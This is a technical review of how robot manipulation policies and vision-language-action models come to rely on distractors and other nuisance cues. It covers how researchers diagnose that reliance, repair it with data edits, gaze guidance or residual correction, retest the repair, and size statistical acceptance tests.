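*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, explains why the first two faults in the table need different responses. If a feature is missing, the robot has to learn it. If the feature exists but was learned badly, the robot needs more data about it, and adding a duplicate would only create more opportunities for spurious correlation.

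They also describe two ways to misdiagnose the problem. When the robot can't explain a person's correction, it may lack a feature or the person may have been careless, and one cause can be mistaken for the other. In the second error, which they call feature confusion, the robot lacks the feature the person has in mind but can explain the correction with another one. For example, if a robot represents only the bowl, and a person guides its gripper to a cup beside the bowl, the correction fits "go to the bowl" well enough. That explanation fails only after corrections in more varied scenes.

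*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes using physical corrections to tell missing features from badly learned ones. The robot plans a path that minimises a cost, rather than cloning actions. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to a laptop.

1. A person pushes the arm off its planned path with a push u.
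2. The robot calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount.
3. It calculates its confidence that the features explain the push, which is a constant divided by (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²). If the confidence is high, it keeps the features and adjusts only their weights.
4. If the confidence is low, it takes an object that has moved since training, shifts the planned and corrected paths back to where the object used to be, and repeats the calculation for each feature.
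5. If a feature now explains the push, the robot had tied it to the object's old position, so it moves the feature along with the object. If no feature explains the push, one is missing, and the robot asks the person to teach it.

They demonstrated this on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee across a table with a laptop and a vase. The laptop had moved, and a person pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position. The laptop and vase features were both zero along the planned and corrected paths, so neither explained the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero on both. The robot correctly concluded that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.

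Lourenço and colleagues evaluate the method only on this one worked example. They report no success rates and no trial in which a feature was missing. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and someone has to choose the threshold for high confidence. When no feature explains a push, u* is zero, so the confidence is the constant divided by ‖u‖², and a push half as hard gives four times the confidence. A gentle correction could therefore pass the threshold even though no feature explains it.

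A cloned policy has no list of named features to test in this way, but a probe can support a similar diagnosis. If the probe recovers the cup's position in familiar places but not 20 cm away from them, the obvious thing to try is adding demonstrations with more varied cup positions. If it fails everywhere, the assessor should first check that the cup is visible to the cameras.

### When ignoring distractors isn't enough

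In *What Matters, When?*, published in September 2026, a team from Fraunhofer IPK and TU Berlin traced a failure from the robot's behaviour into its network. They used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a small policy that takes no instruction and predicts several actions at a time. In Task 1, the robot had to move a randomly placed object to a container in a fixed position. In Task 2, the container's position also varied. The policy learned each task from 100 scripted demonstrations without distractors. In test scenes that also had no distractors, it succeeded 98.5% and 99.7% of the time, respectively.

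The team then added distractor objects and containers that matched the correct ones in colour, shape or neither. With one distractor of each kind, success fell to 39.5% on Task 1 and 14.0% on Task 2.

They found the cause by scoring each stage separately. With three extra objects of the target's colour in Task 2, the robot picked the right object only 39.2% of the time. When it picked the right one, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked correctly 97.5% of the time, but correct placement fell to 33.9%. So the robot could still carry out the movements, but was misled by colour when picking and by shape when placing. The team cautions that this pattern may be specific to the objects they used, because they did not fully counterbalance colour and shape.

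They tried three repairs. The first, augmentation, pastes extra objects and containers into the training images. The second trains one attention head to favour the object or the container, whichever matters at that stage of the task, and to avoid the pasted distractors. The third gives the policy a small cropped picture of the target, without its location. The picture shows the object until a trained predictor detects the placing stage, and then shows the container.

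The table compares the standard policy with one that had only augmentation and one that had all three repairs. The last four rows are for Task 2.

| With the full set of distractors | Standard | Augmentation only | All three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on Task 1 | 39.5% | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Success on Task 2 | 14.0% | 64.0% | 88.5% |
| Shift in internal activity during placing | 0.1993 | 0.0011 | 0.0125 |
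| Separation of picking from placing, relative to clean scenes | 13.1% | 94.8% | 108.5% |
| Separation of left from right containers | 0.0095 | 0.0889 | 0.2037 |
| Correct placement after picking and lifting | 33.3% | 66.3% | 100.0% |

The shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the activity with and without distractors. The three values correspond to angles of about 37°, 3° and 9°. The augmentation-only policy had the smallest shift but put a third of the objects in the wrong place, so placing objects well takes more than ignoring distractors.

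The team's explanation is that the augmentation-only policy kept less information about where the container was. They measured this with a silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 0.2 means a point is roughly 20% closer to its own group.

A low silhouette score doesn't prove the information is missing, though. Suppose the policy's state consists of 100 numbers, each with random variation of standard deviation 1, and one of them averages 6 units higher when the container is on the right. The silhouette score is only about 0.08, because variation in the other 99 numbers puts states in the same group almost as far apart as states in different groups. Yet a probe that used the informative number could tell left from right more than 99% of the time. The augmentation-only policy may have encoded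 the container's position but failed to use it. A probe for the position would help to settle this.

The team describes its internal analysis as correlational, and the comparison involves only three policies. The policy with all three repairs also received a picture of the right container, which could improve its placing regardless of any change in its internal activity. In a separate test, the team swapped the picture of the target cup for one of a distractor, and the robot chose the distractor 35–91% of the time, up from 0–1%. This is good evidence that the policy uses the picture, but not that it uses the left–right separation.

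On a real UR3e arm, the standard and fully repaired policies performed about equally well in clean scenes. Each succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at Task 1, and at Task 2 the standard policy succeeded in 16 and the repaired one in 15. With distractors, the standard policy failed all 40 attempts, while the repaired one succeeded in 13 of 20 at Task 1 and 12 of 20 at Task 2. The team did not repeat the internal analysis on the real robot.

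They also fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 to handle medical instruments, where the right container depended on the state of the instrument. A version trained with a visual cue to the destination chose correctly in 10 of 10 attempts with the cue and 5 of 10 without it, about what guessing would give. Removing the cue didn't affect its other steps. A second version, trained with regularisation, scored 10 of 10 without a visual cue, but its instructions said "left" or "right", so the comparison doesn't show that regularisation solved the problem.

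### Replacing a VLA's internal activity

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, altered policies' internal activity directly. They studied five VLAs in more than 420,000 runs, most of them simulated. In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's activity during one task, then copied it step by step into the same policy while it was supposed to be doing another task in a different scene. In π0.5, they replaced the activity in the last two of 18 layers in the action expert, the part of the network that generates movements.

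At each step, they checked whether the resulting action was closer in direction to the recorded task's action or the current task's. They excluded near-ties and defined the override rate as the share of remaining steps where the action was closer to the recorded task's.

| Model | Episodes | Success at the current task | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
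| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

A random disturbance of the same size gave π0.5 an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, so the rates for GR00T and SmolVLA are not far from what a random disturbance might produce. Counting near-ties lowers the range for the top three models from 96–100% to 53–100%. Near-ties made up 60% of X-VLA's steps but only 0.3% of π0.5's.

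Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies contain movement programs tied to fixed workspace coordinates, and that this is why VLAs fail when objects move. But a high override rate in the last two layers shows only that the policy has largely settled its movement by then, not how it chose that movement. Those layers come just before the output, so replacing all the action-related activity there should make almost any policy repeat the recorded movement, including one that had located its target perfectly.

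In trials on a real UR10e arm, copying in the activity for another task made π0.5 do that task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random disturbances of the same size produced the other task once in 48 runs. The copied activity was tied to a place. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs with the copied activity. Without it, the same policy went to the object's new position.

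SmolVLA's lower rate is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to the way SmolVLA interleaves its language and action layers. But the researchers replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, while they replaced the full output in the other models. Some of SmolVLA's original signal could therefore pass through, which might explain at least some of the difference.

A smaller edit, made earlier in the network, is more informative. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, then adjusted the activity at the instruction's position in one layer of the part that processes images and language. With one such adjustment, π0.5 completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 for a random adjustment of the same size. The edit left the camera images unchanged, so the policy still had to work out the movement from the scene. This is strong evidence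 that the policy uses the goal encoded at the instruction's position. Similar edits restored the goal in four of the five models, all except OpenVLA-OFT.

The study also found information that π0.5 encoded but apparently didn't use. Linear probes could distinguish different kinds of instruction, including ordinary and negated ones, with more than 99% accuracy in every model. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs. A probe could succeed just by detecting the word "don't", though, and its accuracy doesn't show that the network encodes the positions of objects correctly.

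A test that alters the activity without changing the action isn't conclusive either. In another test on π0.5, the researchers replaced the 20 numbers, out of 1,024 in the last layer, that best distinguished between goals. The robot still completed its original task every time for three of five pairs of tasks and 67% of the time for a fourth. They took this as evidence that the network keeps goals separate from movements. But replacing 15 numbers associated with movements gave the same pattern, even though the last layer must determine the movement somehow. The network probably spreads both kinds of information over many more numbers than the researchers replaced. An assessor who finds no effect should replace progressively larger groups of numbers before concluding that a feature is unused.

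### Does a background token describe the background?

Zhang and colleagues present their Nuisance Mass Ratio as a measure of "causal misalignment in learned subspaces". They label each token as robot, task or nuisance by its position in the image, and argue that objects are "spatially disentangled" in the network's tokens but not in raw pixels.

That is doubtful, because a transformer moves information between tokens. Suppose an early layer copies the cup's position into the token for a patch of wall, and a later layer reads it from there. Replacing that token inside the network would change the gripper's movement, but repainting the wall would not. Labelling the token by its place in the image would lead someone to report that the policy relied on the wall when it relied on the cup. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a token for part of the cup might carry the wall's colour.

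Image encoders do something like this. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in a large encoder, DINOv2, had unusually large values and mostly lay over plain background. A probe given one of these tokens predicted the token's position in the image correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary token. But a classifier given one of them identified the car in a photograph 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary token. These tokens had lost much of their local information and gained information about the whole image.

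The effect depends on the encoder. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced it in the largest DINOv2 and found it in two smaller encoders, but not in the smallest DINOv2 they tested. In PVT, an encoder that reduces the image's resolution in stages, the unusual tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for identifying the picture's contents. Where such tokens occur, their location may mean little, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that activating a small set of neurons at other image positions moved the large values there.

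The evidence from VLAs is less direct. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found that in a policy based on π0.5, 12 fixed cells of the image grid received 31.9% of all attention to images, whatever the scene. They traced this to unusually large position codes in the pretrained image encoder. After they added spare tokens to absorb the excess attention and edited the codes, the attention maps followed the objects and grippers. They describe the 12 cells as empty of content, so the result shows that attention maps can mislead, not that background tokens carry information about objects.

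The objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of the Interventional Significance Score, which replaces tokens instead of pixels, and to their claim to have located the misalignment inside the network. In π0.5, the image tokens have already been through a deep image encoder by the time they reach the language model. The objection doesn't invalidate the score as they calculate it, because they blur the camera image before the network has moved any information around. A high score for a wall still means that blurring that part of the picture changed the action.

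An assessor could test for this mixing with two scenes that are identical except that the second has the cup 10 cm further to the right. The assessor records the policy's activity in both, then reruns the first scene with the same random numbers. During the rerun, the assessor replaces the tokens over the wall at one layer with those from the second scene. The wall's pixels are identical in both scenes, so if the gripper now moves further to the right, information about the cup must have reached the wall's tokens by that layer. To check the set-up, the assessor can swap the wall's pixels instead, which should have no effect.

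## Choosing a correction and testing that it worked

The right correction depends on why the policy relies on the wrong thing. If the bowl stood beside the cup in every demonstration, the policy needs scenes where the bowl is somewhere else. But more scenes won't help if one of the inputs already contains part of the answer.

| Diagnosis | Correction | Why it should work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
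| A nuisance always accompanies the right cue | Vary the nuisance and keep the expert's action | The nuisance no longer predicts the action | Covers only the variations used |
| The demonstrations contain only one response | Record the missing response | The policy has an alternative to learn | Needs new recordings |
| An input contains part of the target action | Withhold that input | The policy has nothing to copy | The input may also hold something useful |
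| The policy hasn't learned where to look | Guide its attention during training | Gaze or labels point to the relevant object | Attention may change without reliance changing |
| The policy errs in situations the expert never reached | Ask the expert what to do there | The answers cover those situations | Takes expert time |
| The policy mislocates an object at a new site | Let a user mark the object | The mark replaces the policy's own estimate | Somebody has to be there |

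### Varying the nuisance in the data

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the GroundFscore, distinguish the first two rows mathematically. Let d be the expert's decision, s the shortcut and e the proper evidence. The conditional mutual information I(d; e | s) measures how much the evidence reveals about the decision once the shortcut is known. It is zero if the cup's position can always be predicted from the bowl's, which they call collinearity, or if the expert only ever makes one decision, which they call degeneracy. For example, in every successful demonstration the robot lifts after closing its gripper, so the policy never sees what to do when the gripper has closed on nothing. In both cases, adding more demonstrations of the same kind leaves the quantity at zero.

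Collinearity is easier to fix than degeneracy, because fixing degeneracy requires recordings of some other behaviour. To fix collinearity, an engineer can edit a distractor into the images and keep the recorded action, since an expert would ignore a distractor that is out of the way.

Their training method, PerturBot, changes the data in three ways. It edits distractors into the wrist camera's images, describes the movements in more detail, and adds segments of random motion and failed attempts, relabelled with what the robot actually did. The table shows some of the results for π0.5 on a real robot that put objects into containers, with 50 attempts behind each figure.

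| Training data | Task success | Goes for a distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Distractors added | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Random and failed segments added | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |

The gains in task success from the single changes could be due to chance, but the drops in the targeted failures are too large to be. Each change mainly fixed the fault it targeted, so an engineer who treats only the distractors should expect the robot to keep lifting its gripper with nothing in it.

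An edit is valid only if it leaves the right action unchanged. When the team put distractors anywhere in the wrist camera's view, including in the gripper's path, success was 40%, no better than without them. In theory, one bad edit can do far more damage. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a study of image classifiers, simulated a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples. The examples were noise-free except for one edit, which altered the true cue but kept the old label. Once the classifier had fitted that example, its accuracy fell to zero on cases where the remaining shortcuts pointed the wrong way. This is a worst case, because those shortcuts were perfectly reliable in the training data. Penalizing large weights also made the classifier more tolerant of the bad edit. Still, the result is a good reason to check a sample of the edits by hand.

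Engineers also have to choose which variations to add. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, render each selected moment of a demonstration once normally and once with a nuisance changed, and measure how far the policy's action shifts. They tried 22 nuisance conditions on each of two simulated tasks, changing the colours, the lighting, nearby objects or the surface under the target. Conditions that caused larger average shifts tended to have higher failure rates, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95. Their method then picks examples that cause large shifts of different kinds, and fine-tunes the policy on them with the original actions as labels.

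The table gives success rates for a task in which one arm hands a cube to another.

| Repair examples | Normal scenes | The 22 conditions | New versions of the nuisances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 30% | 2% |
| 20 at random | 80% | 56% | 11% |
| 20 with the largest shifts | 90% | 74% | 32% |
| 20 with large and varied shifts | 97% | 96% | 57% |
| 500 at random | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Twenty chosen examples nearly matched 500 random ones on the conditions available for the repair, but did much worse with new colours, shadow angles and distractor shapes. On the other task, stacking cubes, 30 chosen examples raised the success rate to 76% on the 22 conditions and 48% on new versions, but success on the worst new version stayed at 2%. Repairing only one family of nuisances, such as lighting, left at least one other condition with no successes.

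The pasted distractors in *What Matters, When?* and RoboSaGA's random pictures, both described earlier, also vary the nuisance. Neither method needs a simulator, but both depend on correctly identifying what is irrelevant.

### Removing an input

Removing an input stops a policy from relying on it, but also removes whatever else that input contained. Without the wrist camera, Liu and colleagues' robot rarely went for the distractor, but it selected the object it was told to pick up in only 48% of trials, down from 88%.

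Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, tried to remove only the misleading part of the image. They trained the small policy ACT on a simulated task of passing a red cube between two arms. Six other cubes stayed in the same places in every demonstration. When they took those cubes away, success fell from 89% to 23%, even though the scene was simpler.

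Their version, Causal-ACT, applies the reward-based mask search from the 2019 experiments to the features of an ordinary image encoder rather than those of a β-VAE. It fits the regression to the rewards from 50 episodes. The success rate rose to 82% without the six cubes (the paper's text also gives 88%) and to 96% with them.

The improvement is large, but it isn't good evidence that the search found the causes of the expert's actions. The mask has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 entries, too many to determine from 50 episodes. A random mask already reached 48%, so part of the gain comes from hiding features during training. Chen and colleagues prove that the action is a well-defined function of its causes even when the features are correlated, but not that the search will find those causes. They don't say whether the six cubes were present during the 50 episodes. If the cubes were present, the reward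 would hardly penalise a mask that kept them. If they weren't, the search had access to the test condition.

Varying the cubes worked at least as well. ACT succeeded in 91% of tests after training on demonstrations with one to six distracting cubes in varied colours and positions. Its success rate fell to 34% when every training scene contained six, so the result depended heavily on how closely the training scenes matched the test scene. Causal-ACT has the advantage of needing no new demonstrations.

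### When an input contains part of the answer

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, published in November 2026, Guo and colleagues analyse a case where removing an input is the obvious choice. They leave a large policy unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. The training data come from an operator who takes over when the robot is about to fail. If the large policy outputs the action a_b and the operator chooses a_h, the small network should output the difference, a_h − a_b.

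If the small network receives a_b as an input, it can learn to cancel out the large policy's action. Suppose that the operator moves the gripper to 10 cm on two similar occasions, when the large policy would have moved it to 7 cm and 12 cm. The correct outputs are 3 and −2, and the network can produce both with the formula 10 − a_b. Adding this to a_b gives 10 each time. The small network has then learned the operator's whole action from a few takeovers, in the situations where a far larger model had failed.

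The general proof takes one line. If the network outputs Δ, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs a_b + Δ and is trained to copy the operator directly. Because the network receives a_b as an input, any such policy can be turned into a correction by subtracting a_b. Learning the correction is therefore the same problem as cloning the operator from the same inputs, however much data there is.

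To fix this, they withhold a_b and supply only the size of the large policy's proposed step. They also adjust the training labels to follow the operator's path but keep the large policy's step length, because operators slow down near the target. To limit drift, they penalise large corrections during training, which keeps corrections small where the operator has never taken over.

They tested the choice in a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target area.

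| Policy | Success | Overlap with the target area |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a correction network that receives a_b | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| With a correction network that doesn't | 95.0% | 80.4% |

In many of the failures with a_b, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. On a real robot that put three kinds of plug into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised π0.5's success from 10.0% to 53.3%. HG-DAgger, which retrains the whole policy on the takeovers, reached 20.0% with the same two hours of human work. Each method had only 30 attempts, ten for each plug.

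The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. The equivalence doesn't prove that training will discard the large policy's action, a_b, because a cloned policy that receives a_b could still make good use of it. The same algebra would also apply without a_b if the small network could infer it from the camera images, which both policies see. Withholding a_b probably works because a small network can't easily do this, so anyone who enlarges the network should repeat the comparison. The simulated percentages are consistent with 40 attempts each. If that is the number, the fall from 57.5% to 40.0% could be chance, but the gap between 40.0% and 95.0% could not.

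### Guiding attention with gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) used gaze to teach a VLA where to look. Twenty people each steered a two-armed robot through 40 tasks, 15 times per task, which gave 12,000 demonstrations. They watched the robot's camera feed on a screen while an eye tracker recorded 300 gaze samples a second. The gaze points are therefore already in the coordinates of the robot's images, which isn't the case when a person watches the scene directly.

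The screen showed only one of the robot's three camera views at a time, but the policy receives all three images. The software transfers each gaze point to the other two views in four steps.

1. Use the depth at the gaze point to find its position in space.
2. Project that position into the other views, using the cameras' calibrated positions.
3. Look nearby for image details that match those around the original point, and adjust the position to fit.
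4. If no reliable match exists, for example because something blocks the view, use the centre of the image instead.

On 300 hand-marked frames, the average error was 1.36 image patches, compared with 2.57 for geometry alone. In a check on five tasks, the transfer succeeded for 71.0% of right-wrist targets and 79.4% of left-wrist targets. The remaining targets were placed at the centre of the image.

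The software then blurs each gaze point into a map and adds up the map within each patch, which gives the patch's share of the gaze, G. The policy's attention, S, comes from the last layer that combines the image with the instruction:

S = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q summarises the instruction, K describes the image patches and d is the length of these vectors. Training minimises

action loss + λ Σ G ln(G / S)

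where the sum is the KL divergence over the patches and λ sets the strength of the guidance. If all the gaze but only half the attention is on the cup, the guidance adds just 0.0007 to the loss with λ at 0.001, the best value tested. The finished robot doesn't need an eye tracker.

Pani and colleagues compared π0.5 with and without guidance on 18 real tasks, with 100 attempts per task. With guidance, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved by 3 to 25 percentage points. The same training raised OpenVLA's success on six of the tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%.

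They also tried other attention targets on six tasks, to check whether any guidance would have helped.

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Predictions of a saliency model | 67.2% |
| No guidance | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

So the gain depended on the target, and merely concentrating attention in one place did harm. The saliency model, a network that predicts where people look, provided more than half the gain without an eye tracker. Similarly, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used predicted gaze to raise success on LIBERO's Spatial tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%. The poor result for the centre of the image suggests that GazeAct could easily be improved by applying no guidance to a view when the transfer fails.

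Too much guidance is worse than none. Average success was 38.0% with λ at 10, well below the unguided policy, and 58.0% with λ at 0.01, slightly below it. Since raising λ to ten times its best value removed the whole benefit, an engineer would have to tune λ separately for each policy.

GazeAct changes the attention weights that connect the instruction to the image, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show that the policy relies on different things. In the π0 design, as Pani and Yang describe it, the part of the network that produces actions reads the image tokens through its own attention. Training could therefore move the instruction's attention to the cup while the actions still depended on the bowl.

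The results don't settle whether the guidance mainly corrected reliance on nuisance inputs. Half the attempts took place in familiar scenes and half in scenes with moved objects, new distractors or altered appearance. Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the changed ones, so the gap went from 15.5 to 16.5 points. If the guidance had mainly corrected that reliance, the changed scenes should have gained more. They are an imperfect test, though, because when the target moves, the robot has to move differently as well as ignore distractions. A direct test would move only a distractor and compare how much each policy's actions change, but Pani and colleagues report only success rates and attention maps.

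*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) guides a different part of the network, the last layer of the image encoder. It averages the strength of activity at each position in that layer, converts the result into a map, and penalises the squared difference between this map and a map of the player's gaze. The gaze map also includes fainter spots where the player looked in the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have seen and look ahead to what they will need.

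On 15 Atari games, GABRIL scored an average of 13.0% higher than plain cloning in the normal games and 27.1% higher when the previous action was drawn on the screen, as in the 2019 experiments. The larger gain with this added cue is better evidence than GazeAct's that the correction changed what the policy relies on. But the cue still cut GABRIL's score by about 22%, averaged over the games, compared with about 30% for plain cloning. In the CARLA driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

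Players had no reason to look at the added cue, so their gaze could steer the network away from it. That wouldn't work if the policy inferred its last action from the movement of the objects the player was watching. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore say GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem. Their proof that gaze can make a policy robust also assumes that nuisance inputs never affect where the expert looks, and that the gaze map contains everything the policy needs. They acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice.

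### Letting people correct the policy

If the policy and the expert disagree in situations the policy reaches on its own, the expert can say what to do there. The expert can either answer chosen questions, as in the 2019 expert-query algorithm, or decide when to take over, as in HG-DAgger. In the cup and bowl example, someone still has to move one of the two objects before either method can help.

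A user can also correct the image points a policy relies on, rather than its actions. *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, July 2026) trains a policy that first predicts a few task-relevant points in the image, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole, and then chooses its actions from those points and its joint readings. For training, a person marks the points in the first frame of each demonstration, and tracking software follows them through the rest. Before a run, the user can check the predicted points and, if they are wrong, click on the right places, which the tracker then follows.

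The policy has to learn to use such corrections. The network represents each point by a long list of numbers and converts the list into two coordinates. A correction converts the clicked coordinates back into a list. Training switches at random between predicted and corrected lists so that the policy acts properly on both. Without this switching, success with corrections in familiar scenes fell from 84.4% to 25.5%.

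The table gives average success over three simulated tasks, with 90 attempts per figure. The standard policy is a diffusion policy without points.

| Test scenes | Standard policy | Predicted points | Corrected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 67.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| New positions | 45.6% | 55.6% | 70.0% |
| New tabletop pattern | 54.4% | 45.6% | 76.7% |
| New positions and pattern | 28.9% | 34.4% | 67.8% |

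Corrections made almost no difference in familiar scenes but nearly doubled the success rate when both the positions and the pattern were new. When a real robot folded a towel among colourful blocks, they raised the success rate by about 80 percentage points.

The design also gives the user unusually direct control over what the policy relies on. Once the user has set every point, the camera images can affect the actions only through the coordinates the tracker supplies, so the tabletop pattern can do harm only by causing tracking errors. The corrections help diagnose failures too. If correcting the points restores success, the policy had failed to locate the object. If the policy still fails, as it did in roughly 30% of attempts with new positions, it probably hasn't learned the movement that the new position requires.

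Someone has to choose the points before training, though, and a point doesn't encode depth or which way a cup's handle faces. Murooka and colleagues also report that the tracker can fail when an object deforms severely or stays hidden for a long time.

Guo and colleagues use another method to correct models they cannot retrain. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they add the robot's positions at the start and end of each takeover to the model's next prompt. In simulation, this raised its success rate at putting a mug in a microwave from 94.8% to 99.6%, and at attaching a camera to a tripod from zero to 50%. Two or three takeovers were often enough to stop most failures of the same type. But the method adjusts only occasional target positions, so it doesn't help with delicate movements that need continuous control.

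### How one repair can expose another shortcut

Suppose a mat also lies beside the cup in every demonstration, and the policy is again a weighted sum of positions. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the cup, the bowl and the mat a third of the weight each. The engineer then replaces the demonstrations with new ones in which the bowl moves independently but the mat still lies beside the cup. Further training reduces the bowl's weight to zero and raises the cup's and the mat's to a half each.

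| Policy | Weights on cup, bowl and mat | Miss if only the bowl moves 10 cm | Miss if only the mat moves 10 cm | Miss if both move 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 6.7 cm |
| After the repair | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

A test that moved only the bowl would show a complete cure, but the policy now relies more on the mat than before.

Alavi shows that a repair can cause new failures even if no other shortcut gains weight. In this model, each cue's weight is added if the cue favours the right action and subtracted if it favours the wrong one, and the robot acts correctly when the total is positive. For example, the book-pulling robot might give the stacked book a weight of 2, the background colour 3 and the lighting 2. If the background is misleading but the lighting favours the right action, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the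 robot pulls correctly. A repair that removes its reliance on the lighting also removes a bad cue that was offsetting a worse one, so the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the robot pulls the wrong way.

The worst case never gets worse in Alavi's model, just as the table shows a smaller miss when both objects move. When the background and the lighting are both misleading, the total improves from −3 to −1, but the robot still fails. Full repair isn't always necessary, because the robot acts correctly in every case once the true cue outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks that classified images, but didn't test robots.

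### The retest

The retest has to distinguish a policy that has really been repaired from one that has memorized the repair examples, lost an ability or switched to another shortcut. I would run its steps in this order.

1. **Set the rules first.** Before any retraining, write down the pass marks and set aside some nuisances for the final test. Nobody should use those to choose the training data or settings such as λ.
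2. **Repeat the original measurement.** Use the same scenes, changes and threshold, and the same random numbers if the policy uses them. For the cup and the bowl, move each object alone by 10 cm. A policy with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 shifts by 9.5 cm and 0.5 cm, within the 1 cm tolerance both times. Hiding the bowl from the old policy would pass the bowl test but fail the cup test.
3. **Don't judge a repair by the quantity it trained.** After gaze guidance, attention maps will look more human almost by construction. Changes to the scene are a more independent test.
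4. **Test new nuisances.** Include both new versions, such as a different bowl, and new kinds, such as reflections if training varied only objects. D'urso and colleagues' result of 96% on the conditions available for the repair and 57% on new versions shows how much the first figure can flatter a policy, and they did not test new kinds.
5. **Check normal performance.** Run the old and new policies in pairs from the same starting scenes, as in the test matrix. The check is necessary because 20 random repair examples cut success in normal scenes from 96% to 80%.
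6. **Look for a replacement shortcut.** Repeat the whole search for nuisance inputs, starting with those that ranked just below the repaired one. Then change them in pairs, some with the repaired nuisance and some without. Ten nuisances make 45 pairs, which is practical in simulation.
7. **Compare with a control.** Train another copy for equally long on equally many examples, but without the supposed active ingredient, such as ordinary demonstrations in place of edited ones. Train several copies of each, since two runs of the same method can settle on different shortcuts.

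A failed retest also helps the engineer choose the next correction. If the action still follows the bowl in familiar scenes, the engineer should check that the repair examples really separated the bowl from the cup. If the policy passes in familiar scenes but fails with a new bowl, it needs more varied examples. If only normal performance has fallen, the repair examples may have too much weight in training. D'urso and colleagues gave theirs half the weight of the original demonstrations and found that weights above about three quarters tended to damage normal behaviour.

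## Using the diagnosis in safety checks

A policy that passes the retest no longer follows the bowl, but the robot may still be unsafe. Somebody has to decide whether to deploy it and when to stop it, and justify both decisions in writing. A reliance measurement can help with each of these tasks, but it isn't enough on its own for any of them.

| Use | What a reliance measurement adds | What it can't show |
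|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests before deployment | Which inputs to vary, and how close the policy came to missing | How often the robot will fail |
| Detecting trouble during operation | Which known faults to watch for | Whether the current attempt is failing |
| Supporting a written safety case | A reason to expect similar results in similar scenes | That no untested input matters |

### From a suspicion to an acceptance test

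For each suspected nuisance, the assessor should write down a closed-loop test before running it. The changes and scenes come from the specification, and the assessor adds the number of runs, what counts as a failure, and how many failures are allowed. For example, the test might move the bowl up to 10 cm from its usual place, in 299 different arrangements, and require the robot to pick up the cup every time.

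The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty successes in a row may look convincing in a demonstration, but a robot that fails one time in eight could also achieve them. A test can continue after a failure if the assessor has planned for it. At most one failure in 473 runs, or at most two in 628, supports the same 1% limit.

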